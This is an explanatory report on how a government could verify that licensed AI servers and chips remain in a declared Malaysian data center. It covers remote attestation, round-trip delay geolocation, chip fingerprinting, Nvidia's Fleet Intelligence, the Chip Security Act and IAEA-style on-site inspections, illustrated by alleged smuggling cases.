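Tinfoil, which sells private AI computing, says that an automated process on GitHub builds each release of its product from open source code, signs the expected measurements and enters them in a public log. Customers can see which source code a measurement is supposed to belong to, and Tinfoil can't secretly change the expected value. Customers still have to trust GitHub's build process unless somebody repeats the build.

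### Changes after startup

A server can pass the check and load unauthorized software an hour later. Spina and colleagues consider this the main gap in current practice, which is mostly to test a machine once, when it starts. Intel's processors have registers that can record software loaded later, but AMD's have no direct equivalent, according to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*. Lucid's guide obscures this difference by listing an AMD field called REPORT_DATA as a runtime measurement, although elsewhere it says report data holds the nonce.

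Spina and colleagues propose repeating the check while the server runs, every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the TEE would hash important operating system tables and watch for unexpected programs and network connections. They acknowledge that some changes to a running system do not alter those tables, and that an attacker who imitates normal behavior would not set off an alarm.

Their design also makes independent checking harder. A program inside or next to the TEE examines the raw evidence and releases only a signed verdict. This protects the operator's secrets and avoids sending gigabytes of memory contents every minute, but it prevents the government from repeating the examination. The government would instead have to rebuild the examining program and check that program's measurement. Birkholz and colleagues describe the general method, in which the verifier's machine first attests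 to the relying party, which accepts the verifier's results only if the machine passes. The government could use this method whenever it lacks the staff to process 90,000 reports itself.

### The AI chips still depend on Nvidia's services

The government can check an AMD processor's signatures on its own computer, using saved certificates. For Nvidia's AI chips, the customer in Lucid's guide sends the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a result. The customer then trusts Nvidia to run the service honestly as well as to make trustworthy chips. Spina and colleagues want every attestation to disclose this kind of dependence, but they don't rank either arrangement above the other, because the right choice depends on whom the relying party is willing to trust.

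Choosing another company's attestation service may not help. Intel offers one that tests evidence from its own processors but forwards the AI chips' evidence to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's is down, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result.

Nvidia also has a verifier that runs on the customer's machine. According to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, it compares the values locally but still uses Nvidia's online services for the expected values and revocation status. For isolated networks, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that keeps copies of both on site and requires an agreement with Nvidia. With local copies, the government can at least see whether Nvidia has changed an expected value, and it can continue testing during an outage.

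It can't calculate those values itself, because Nvidia distributes the firmware as finished binaries. Outsiders can also find it unclear what the values cover. A developer who had worked out the attestation procedure still had to ask about this on Nvidia's user forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. A rebuild avoids circular checking for Lucid's software, but checking Nvidia's firmware remains circular because Nvidia certifies the keys, supplies the expected values, and decides which chips and firmware versions are still acceptable.

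### What the government trusts the chip maker to do

Some makers generate a chip's signing key outside the chip and copy it in, so whoever generated the key can keep a copy. Flashbots' *ZTEE* gives a secret in Intel's SGX, an early TEE, as an example. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends generating the key on the chip itself. The factory then never handles the private key, but it must still prevent employees from submitting a public key of their own for certification.

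The government also trusts the design and the factory. Flashbots estimates that a hidden circuit triggered by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so it has plenty of room for one. After manufacture, as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and delivery.

A chip maker publishes the advisories about flaws in its own chips, and it has commercial reasons to delay bad news. For example, a revocation that disqualified 10,000 servers would anger the customer who had bought them.

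National interests also matter, because a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and most of them are in countries allied with the United States, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls. The US government announced the backdoor, and the chip never came into wide use, partly because of privacy objections. A rival state would worry more about a secret backdoor.

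Physical access to a machine can defeat these guarantees, and Flashbots notes that TEE makers exclude attackers with such access from their threat models. In the example, the operator has this access because the servers are in its own building. An attestation also does not show which building the servers are in, although Lucid's page on TEEs claims that hardware proves where a computation runs.

### Chips from several makers

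One remedy is to use processors from more than one maker. O'Gara and colleagues argue that a variety of designs limits the damage from a successful attack, because a flaw in one design affects only some of the chips. But if half of the 10,000 servers have AMD processors and half have Intel processors, a leaked AMD key still lets the operator lie about the 5,000 with AMD processors.

The government gains more if chips from two makers report the same fact. An ordinary AI server doesn't provide this, even though it contains a processor from AMD or Intel and AI chips from Nvidia. The processor reports the software image and the AI chips report on themselves, so neither report can be used to check the other. The government therefore needs both makers to be honest, which lengthens its list of trusted components. A separate security chip on the server's board could record the same startup software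 as the processor, and the government could compare the two records. Flashbots uses such a comparison in its proposal for tying an attestation to a data center.

Competing makers may also share a supplier. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both AMD and Nvidia, so buying from both does not protect the government against a dishonest factory.

A buyer can already choose between AMD and Intel for the main processor, but has less choice for AI chips. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia introduced TEE support with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and planned it for the next generation, Blackwell. Lucid's guide covers only Nvidia's AI chips, although AMD and Intel also sell AI chips. Before accepting an alternative, a government should ask the maker for a documented report format, a public root certificate and published reference values.

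Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are also designing AI chips, and this may eventually widen the choice of chips. But these companies also run data centers, so if Amazon used its own chips to attest to its own servers, it would be the root of trust for its own claim.

### Open designs

Outsiders can look for flaws and backdoors in a chip's root of trust if its design is public. OpenTitan is a design for a small security chip that Flashbots describes as partly open, because its developers publish the logic but not the final layout that goes to the factory. Researchers can test some of its defenses against leaks of secret keys with the logic alone. As a standalone chip on a server's circuit board, OpenTitan can check the server's startup firmware, but it can't monitor what happens inside an AI chip.

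Caliptra is closer to what the government needs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into larger data center chips, including AI chips. Caliptra measures the chip's firmware and signs the result. The rest of the chip can remain secret, and the chipmaker still certifies Caliptra's key. A buyer should ask which version of Caliptra a particular AI chip contains, if any, and whether the chipmaker has altered it.

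Publishing the design of a whole AI chip is much harder. Factories keep their manufacturing processes confidential, and releasing a chip's final layout would reveal some of the details. When Flashbots wrote, the most advanced process with public details had a nominal feature size of 130 nanometers, compared with about 2 for the newest. Flashbots estimates that making the same chip at 130 nanometers instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much. An AI chip made at 130 nanometers could not compete. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, also rewards makers for keeping their designs confidential.

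Even when a chip's design is fully open, people can't check the chip the way they check software, by compiling the source code again and comparing the files. Almost nobody can manufacture a second H100, and two correctly made chips are never physically identical. To find out whether a chip matches its published design, someone has to look inside it.

### Looking inside the chips

In the most reliable method, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope, destroying the chip in the process. Flashbots reports that such methods can detect even very subtle alterations. Because the test destroys the chips, the government can examine only a sample, and never the chips it will rely on. If someone has altered 1% of the 80,000 AI chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. If only eight chips have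 been altered, the chance is about 3%. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the sample costs $9 million.

The laboratory also needs a reference for its photographs. Comparing chips with one another reveals one that differs from the rest, but not a backdoor that is in all of them. To find such a backdoor, the laboratory needs the layout, which the designer and the factory keep secret. Flashbots suggests that the factory could show the layout to a committee, whose members would confirm that a reference image matches it. The factory would choose the members, which weakens the arrangement, but one honest member would be enough to expose a false image.

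Other methods leave the chip intact. X-ray imaging gives excellent pictures but needs a machine the size of a building. Infrared light passes through silicon and can show roughly where the transistors are, and it is cheap enough that many more chips could be inspected. It doesn't show the wiring, it can miss small alterations, and it requires the back of the chip to be bare, which rules out some protective coverings. Flashbots lists how well infrared imaging works on chips with smaller features as an open research question, and AI chips have some of the smallest features. O'Gara and colleagues add that the size and complexity of modern chips make it harder for an attacker to find the right place to tamper, but also harder for an inspector to notice tampering.

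A government that can afford to destroy a sample of AI chips could have them taken apart today, though without the layout it would mainly learn whether the chips are alike. Routine inspection of every chip is still a proposal. In Flashbots' version, a random draw assigns chips to inspectors and later to buyers, so a dishonest maker can't send an altered chip to a friendly inspector or a chosen victim. Other inspectors recheck some of the chips that passed, and the organizers mix in a few known bad chips to catch inspectors who skip the inspection. Neither approach would reveal a copied key, because copying need not leave any mark on the chip.

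## Establishing from a distance where the hardware is

The government's license restricts the 10,000 servers to one data center in Malaysia, but an ordinary attestation looks the same whether a chip is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

This gap also weakens the attestation itself, because if the government doesn't know where a server is, it doesn't know who could have opened it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers have broken into TEEs by attaching a device to the memory connections, for less than $1,000.

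### Timing a reply

The simplest way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to reply. The government sets up a server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark records the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

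Suppose that the data center and the landmark are both near Kuala Lumpur:

| Round trip | The chip is within | What the reply rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Hainan, the large island in China's south, about 1,900 km away | Singapore, about 300 km away |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away | Hainan |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Beijing, about 4,300 km away | Shanghai, about 3,750 km away |

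Radio signals, and light in some newer hollow fibers, travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond. If an operator could afford such a link, the government should assume that a reply with a 10 ms round trip could have come from up to 1,500 km away, which would still rule out Hainan.

The operator can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so it can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, unless it can answer without the chip. Satellite positioning doesn't have this protection. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, GPS signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

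The method is also fairly cheap. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that covering the world would take 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google Cloud servers instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise.

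### Delays, detours and copied keys

Any delay that isn't travel time, such as the time spent signing, widens the limit. When Rezabek and colleagues timed attestations from Intel processors, each took about 50 ms on Google's cloud and about 1.1 seconds on their own machine. Counting 50 ms of signing as travel would add 5,000 km to the limit. The government can subtract the signing time if it knows it, but every millisecond of error shifts the limit by 100 km. An operator that finds a way to sign faster than the government expects can use the saved time to move the chip farther away.

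Network routes cause a similar problem, because cables don't run straight and network companies exchange traffic in whichever cities suit them. If the landmark's messages to a data center in the same city went through Singapore, the detour would add about 6 ms to the round trip and 600 km to the limit. Busy equipment along the way adds varying delays, so the government should repeat the test and keep the shortest time. It can also use several landmarks, because the chip has to be within the limit of every one of them.

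A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has moved, and an operator that had moved its chips would blame the network. The license could avoid this argument by requiring every chip to answer within 10 ms at least once a day and treating any chip that fails as missing until someone finds it. The government also needs to run or rent the landmarks, because whoever controls a landmark can make it report whatever response time they like.

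Suppose the operator ships some of its chips to Shanghai and leaves a decoy computer in Malaysia to forward the nonces. The trip to Shanghai and back takes at least 37 ms, so the replies are late. But if the operator has copied a chip's secret key, the decoy can sign the nonce itself and answer on time. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the keys with focused ion beams or laser scanning microscopes. This would be laborious, because the operator would need a different key for every chip it wanted to move. An operator that got the keys from an insider at the factory would avoid that work.

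### A second signature from the data center

In Data Center Execution Assurance, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, the data center vouches for the machine, and no distance is measured. The server has to produce signed reports from both its main processor, which has a TEE, and its Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the separate security chip that can also record a training run. The processor's maker certifies the processor's key, and the data center certifies that the TPM's key belongs to one of its own machines.

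Two signatures aren't enough, because an operator could run its program on a processor in its own building and forward every TPM request to a legitimate machine in a reputable data center. Both signatures would be genuine but come from different places, so the design ties the two reports together.

When the server starts, the TPM records hashes of its basic software, including the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. The server then creates a signing key that works only while those hashes match the approved software, and the TPM certifies this key. The program in the TEE puts a hash of the key's public half into the report that the processor signs. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the processor's report and one from the TPM. It checks that the key whose hash is in the processor's report signed the TPM's report, that the startup measurements in the two reports agree,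 and that the TPM's certificate comes from the data center. The certificate identifies the machine, since two servers with the same software record the same measurements. Flashbots adds that a time limit on the replies helps expose a long-distance relay.

Rezabek and colleagues built a version for customers who rent a whole machine and run their own hypervisor on it. They timed the steps over 500 runs and put the full check at roughly 0.6 seconds. They also describe six kinds of attack by someone who controls all the software on the host machine, and use arguments and a formal proof to show that the attacks fail, but they didn't try the attacks. The proof assumes that the attacker can't touch the hardware, so it doesn't cover a data center that opens its own machines.

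The researchers assume that a data center won't do this, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its customers' hardware. That is plausible for a large cloud company whose customers worry about their secrets, but less convincing for checking compliance with an export license. Customers would leave a data center that spied on them, but the operator in the example might welcome one that certified servers it had sent to China. Only the government would have a reason to punish the data center, and only if it found out. If the operator also owns the building, it would be certifying its own machines, which adds nothing to its declaration. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside authority could certify machines on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records.

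Of the five cloud companies the researchers compared, only Google fully supported what the design needs, for both rented virtual machines and whole machines. The design works with Intel's processors but not yet with AMD's, which lack a way to record software loaded after startup. It locates only the main processor, so the AI chips need the shared nonce described earlier to show that they belong to the same session.

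### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is simpler. Flashbots explains that when a data center installs a server, the processor generates an identity number, and the data center signs a statement that this number is in its inventory. The processor includes the number in every attestation, and the verifier looks for a signed statement with the same number. Any data center company could adopt the scheme.

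An endorsement shows who claims to own the machine but not whether its hypervisor is sound, so a dishonest employee could run a modified hypervisor on endorsed hardware and spy on customers. Data Center Execution Assurance covers that risk, and Rezabek and colleagues recommend using it together with endorsements. For a license that concerns location, Intel's simpler scheme would give the government most of what Data Center Execution Assurance would.

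Both depend on the data center's records staying accurate. Flashbots describes how a dishonest data center could remove an endorsed machine from the building. The machine would keep its identity number and pass until the endorsement expired or the data center updated its inventory. If endorsements lasted 90 days, 200 servers removed the day after a renewal could keep passing for almost three months. Shorter endorsements would help only if somebody checked that the servers were still there before each renewal. A delay test would detect a move to Shanghai sooner, but not a move to a warehouse across town.

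Google offers something similar for its own machines. Anyone can look up the identifier from an Intel attestation in its public registry and see whether the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots would prefer Intel's scheme, which isn't limited to one company, but has added Google's lookup to its checking software because the lookup is available now.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

Tee and Happel try to make copied keys useless by identifying each chip from small physical differences between chips of the same type, some of which affect timing. In their test program, the many processing units of an AI chip race to add 1 to a shared counter, repeatedly. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and a record of that order is the chip's fingerprint.

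An operator could save a single fingerprint and replay it after moving the chip. To prevent this, the program takes a random number, called a seed, that changes the race and therefore the fingerprint. Before the chips are sold, someone runs the program on each chip with many seeds and stores the fingerprints. Later, a landmark sends a seed it has not used before, compares the chip's fingerprint with the one stored for that seed, and measures how long the reply took.

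The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program 10 times per seed on each, using two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They stored eight of every 10 runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). A separate test on eight chips with 16 seeds confirmed that different seeds give clearly different fingerprints.

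These are good results for a first attempt, but they come from 24 AI chips, and the government would have to recognize 80,000. Even if the single-run accuracy held at that scale, about 960 chips would fail to match in each round. Tee and Happel expect a larger set of chips to need more runs per chip. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change in temperature, and a server shipped to Malaysia would go through all three.

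Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the round trip to Shanghai takes about 37 ms. An operator that made the program 1.3% faster, for instance by raising the chip's clock speed, could offset the entire round-trip time and hide the distance. The researchers recognize this risk and call for repeated attempts to break the method, but they tested only whether fingerprints could tell chips apart, not whether they could help locate one.

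The stored fingerprints would also need protection, because anyone with a copy could program a decoy to give the right answers. The government would have to trust whoever recorded and kept the fingerprints, instead of trusting that nobody had copied the chips' keys. This would be an improvement if the government recorded and kept the fingerprints itself.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The location check that operators are most likely to encounter is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centers install on their servers to monitor their AI chips and report where the chips are. It was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling.

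Nvidia has since made it harder for cloud companies to decline the program. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that AI cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips must use the program. According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, the program is meant to let export officials audit the chips, and Nvidia claims that it already covers more than 100,000. The servers in the example contain 80,000 AI chips, so the claimed worldwide total is only slightly larger than the number of chips under one big license.

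TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or exactly how audits will verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has announced no penalties. An earlier Reuters report, relayed by PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, described a form of delay measurement that used Nvidia's own servers as landmarks. According to TecnoAndroid, the program works with Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but uses signed attestations only for the last two. An auditor would therefore have much weaker grounds for believing that data attributed to a Hopper chip, such as an H100, came from that chip.

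Press accounts also conflict on who receives the data. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the program doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips on its own. But TecnoAndroid and Jacobs both say it sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Both accounts could be true if Nvidia hosts the data for its customers without looking at it, which would fit Tom's Hardware's report that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data. A government planning to rely on the program should get the answer in writing and ask for the chips' signed reports instead of a summary displayed by Nvidia.

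Even with clear answers, Nvidia would be supplying the check on its own sales. If it found that a customer had diverted 10,000 servers, it could lose that customer and face questions about what it knew. Nvidia already cites its own counts to defend its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called those dealings "completely normal" and, according to Tom's Hardware, said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips at Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia is creating a chief compliance officer role, but Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the officer will answer to Huang as well as to the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, expects the role to be mostly ceremonial.

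The government in the example already depends on Nvidia to certify the chips' keys and to supply the expected firmware values. If it also accepted Nvidia's landmarks and Nvidia's record of the results, one company could approve a missing chip at every stage. The government could reduce that dependence at little cost by running its own landmarks. The program that runs on the servers is open source, so the government can inspect and rebuild it.

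### The Chip Security Act

The US may soon require location verification by law. The May 2025 version of US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require it on advanced chips before export. The bill called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at the time, as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, but didn't prescribe a method.

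The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Besides location verification, the committee's version would make chip manufacturers report credible information about diversion and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that this version would cost the federal government $12 million through 2031.

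In early December 2026 the bill was close to passage. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The final text was still to come, but people familiar with the talks told her that the changes were minimal. She describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. If the final text lets exporters choose between the two, much will depend on the Commerce Department's rules, because a landmark's measurements put a physical limit on where a chip can be, while an inventory may be only a list the customer keeps.

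Industry groups opposed the bill in 2025 as burdensome, and one that includes Nvidia argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. That argument is harder to make now that Nvidia requires tracking of its own customers, although a program that works for cooperative data centers may still fail against smugglers. The concern about foreign buyers has held up better. Transformer reports that Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips and that some buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Delay measurement doesn't require a remote off switch or expose the data that a chip processes, but buyers have to be able to confirm this.

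### Chips that nobody asks

All these methods start from a list of known chips, so they can't find undeclared ones. If the next hall held 2,000 undeclared servers, no landmark would send them a nonce, so nobody would be expecting a reply.

Distance methods also can't distinguish one rack from another. Even if the government could measure the round trip to within a tenth of a millisecond, it would know the chip's distance only to within 10 km, and a city can have several data centers within that range. A data center's certificate identifies the company that vouches for the machine, and sometimes the region, but not the rack.

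Suppose an inspector at rack 14 reads a serial number that is on the government's list, and a landmark confirms that the chip registered under that number has just answered within 10 ms. The chip could still be in the next row or in a building down the road, and the machine in the rack could be an empty case with the right label.

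## Inspecting the hardware on site

Somebody has to visit the data center and test the hardware to find out whether a rack holds a working server or an empty case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked on a similar problem for decades. Its inspectors visit plants whose owners know the buildings far better and may want to deceive them. Many of their methods would also work in data centers.

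For the 10,000 servers, the government would first get the operator's inventory. It should then choose the date and the sample itself, because the verifier employs the inspectors and someone there could warn the operator. Inspectors would need access to every room and box. They would test the sampled machines, compare the building's power use and cooling with the declared load, and leave seals or cameras behind. Their report would list everything they asked to see but could not.

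### The inventory and the date

The inventory should give each server's serial number, its hall, row and rack, and its state, such as running, in storage or away for repair. It should also give the identity numbers of the main processor and the eight AI chips inside, because a serial number sticker is much easier to move than a chip's signing key. The government compares this list with its own export records before inspectors visit the site.

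Servers break, so the list will change every day. The operator also has to keep a chain of custody, which is a record of where each piece of hardware has been and who has held it. When a technician replaces a faulty chip, the record should show where the old one went. Otherwise the operator could easily move chips out of the building by claiming they were sent for repair.

The operator should commit to its inventory list before it knows when the inspectors will come. At some nuclear fuel factories, the IAEA uses an electronic "mailbox" for this. The factory enters what it has received and produced, cannot change an entry afterwards, and keeps the material in place for an agreed time in case an inspector arrives. An AI operator could put a hash of each day's inventory in a public log. If it learned on Tuesday that inspectors were coming, it could not rewrite Monday's list to explain a gap.

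Short notice matters for the same reason. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972 lets it make some routine inspections without notice. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement introduced in 1997, a state usually gets 24 hours' notice, but it may get as little as two hours when inspectors already on a site ask to see another building there. States also have to give inspectors visas that last at least a year, because a new application before each trip would alert the state to the visit. The government in the example could write similar terms into the license. It would also need Malaysia's consent, because the license binds the operator but doesn't give foreign officials the right to enter a building in Malaysia.

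An operator given two hours' notice could not bring 100 servers back from Shanghai but could move some between halls, so no hardware should enter, leave or move within the site from the time notice is given until the inspectors finish.

### How many servers to test

If a pair of inspectors needs 20 minutes per server, four pairs would take about five months to test all 10,000. They could test a random sample of 300 in just over three days.

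Let N be the number of declared servers, k the number missing and n the number in the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one gap is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that happen to avoid every gap. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 servers are missing. The first server drawn is present with a chance of 9,900/10,000, the second with a chance of 9,899/9,999, and so on. Multiplying 300 such fractions gives about 0.047, so the sample finds at least one gap about 95% of the time.

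| Servers missing | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 29 |

The right sample size therefore depends on the smallest loss the government cares about. The IAEA plans around a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what a first bomb might take. There is no agreed figure for AI servers. A government that worries about ten missing servers could make several visits instead of checking a larger sample in one visit. If the same ten stayed missing, checking a fresh sample of 300 on each of three visits would raise the chance of finding a gap from 26% for one visit to 60% for all three.

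Inspectors should sample individual servers rather than whole racks. They may prefer whole racks because it saves walking, but such a sample can easily miss servers that were removed a rack at a time. Suppose each rack holds eight servers and the operator has emptied 13 of the 1,250 racks, removing 104 servers. A sample of 38 whole racks covers 304 servers but has only about a 33% chance of including an empty rack.

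The inspectors also need a way to select servers at random that neither side can control. Before the visit, the government could publish the hash of a long secret number. When the inspectors arrive, the operator supplies its own number, then the government reveals the secret one, and a published formula uses both to generate a list of 300 servers. The operator can't predict the list, and a bribed inspector can't swap out a server that the operator doesn't want inspected. The inspectors should also examine every machine that had problems in the remote check, including the 25 servers that did not respond and the 5 that reported an unexpected measurement.

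### Every room and every box

Operators have legitimate secrets, such as the names of their customers. The Additional Protocol handles this with "managed access", which lets a state cover sensitive equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to answer. A data center could likewise cover screens and customer labels, but not the servers. The inspectors should follow power cables and cooling pipes through walls and measure corridors against the floor plan, because a hall left off the plan still needs electricity and takes up space.

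Boxed servers deserve special attention because they can't answer a nonce. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to the US Senate Banking Committee about Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips he had earlier claimed to have counted. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* reports that he said Nvidia had sent people to Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia, who found no evidence to support the claims of diversion. When senators pressed him, he added that some of the chips shipped to Megaspeed were still in boxes, and that his staff felt "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped shipments to the company.

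Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still looking into it, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The boxes may not have been the only reason Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. According to US officials cited in IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, a month before the sales stopped.

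The summary "No evidence of diversion" could be accurate for such a visit and still mislead anyone who did not know about the boxes. An inspection report should therefore state how many machines the inspectors tested, how many they asked to see but were not shown, what reason they were given, and who gave it.

The license should also specify the consequences of a refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and that an agreement can also make the refusal itself a violation. For a license with a fixed number of servers, a simpler rule may work better, which is to count any box the inspectors can't open as empty. If 60 boxes stayed shut, the government would record 60 missing servers. It would not have to guess at the operator's motives,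 and an honest operator could correct the count by opening the boxes.

US export law has penalties of this kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. According to Mondaq's *BIS End-Use Checks*, when BIS can't complete a check, it can put the foreign company on its Unverified List without finding that the company did anything wrong. Exporters then can't use license exceptions for that company. If the host government is blocking the check and 60 more days pass, BIS starts proceedings to move the company to the stricter Entity List. This second rule also puts some pressure on governments, because their companies suffer.

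### Telling a server from a replica

The sampling formula assumes that inspectors recognize every gap they look at. If someone has filled the 100 gaps with replicas and the inspectors recognize a replica only half the time, a sample of 300 has about a 78% chance of exposing one, down from 95%. If they never recognize a replica, the chance is zero even if they inspect all 10,000.

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that replicas stood in for real servers at two inspections. The US Department of Justice alleges that the group set out some of its fake servers in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and that the real servers had already gone to China in unmarked boxes. The group allegedly used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before that inspection, Ting-Wei Sun, a broker and one of the accused, and another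 broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, switched their serial number stickers and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that it succeeded.

The inspectors may have contributed to the problem. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Super Micro manager in Taiwan, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the customer to control what auditors could see. He also allegedly helped produce false leases that made the customer appear to have enough data center space for its purchases. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds an allegation that a company auditor who should have been on site for a separate inspection was elsewhere, being entertained at the customer's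 expense.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026. Chang remains a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as unproven in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports the company's statement that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

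If the allegations are true, some checks would have exposed the replicas and others would not:

| Check | Likely result in the warehouse | How a better-prepared smuggler could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Count boxes and read the labels | Everything appears to be there | No response needed |
| Open the machines and look inside | Missing or false parts, unless the copies were good on the inside too | Fill the cases with cheap but convincing parts |
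| Start the machines and send them nonces | No signed replies | Relay the nonces to the real servers, or copy their keys |
| Read the electricity meter | Little to learn, because real servers in storage use no power either | No response needed |
| Ask the landlord about the leases | The landlord doesn't recognize them | Find a landlord who will lie |
| Watch the warehouse's camera recordings from the days before | Two people moving stickers | Switch off the cameras |

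The last check is realistic, because surveillance cameras did record the alleged relabeling, and the Justice Department has published stills. But starting the machines is the most useful test. If half the machines in a warehouse are replicas, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one, so starting five machines would have been more useful than reading thousands of labels. The inspectors could also have asked why a customer that had spent so much on AI servers was keeping them in boxes instead of using them to earn money.

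### Testing a machine in its rack

A relay defeats the nonce test only if the machine can communicate with the outside. The inspectors should therefore have the operator take the sampled server out of service and unplug its network cables. They then connect their own computer to the server with a short cable, restart the server and send it fresh nonces. If the processor and all eight AI chips return valid signed replies, and their identity numbers match the inventory, the licensed chips are almost certainly inside that server. The inspectors should also open the server, count the chips and look for anything that doesn't belong, such as a radio link to another machine.

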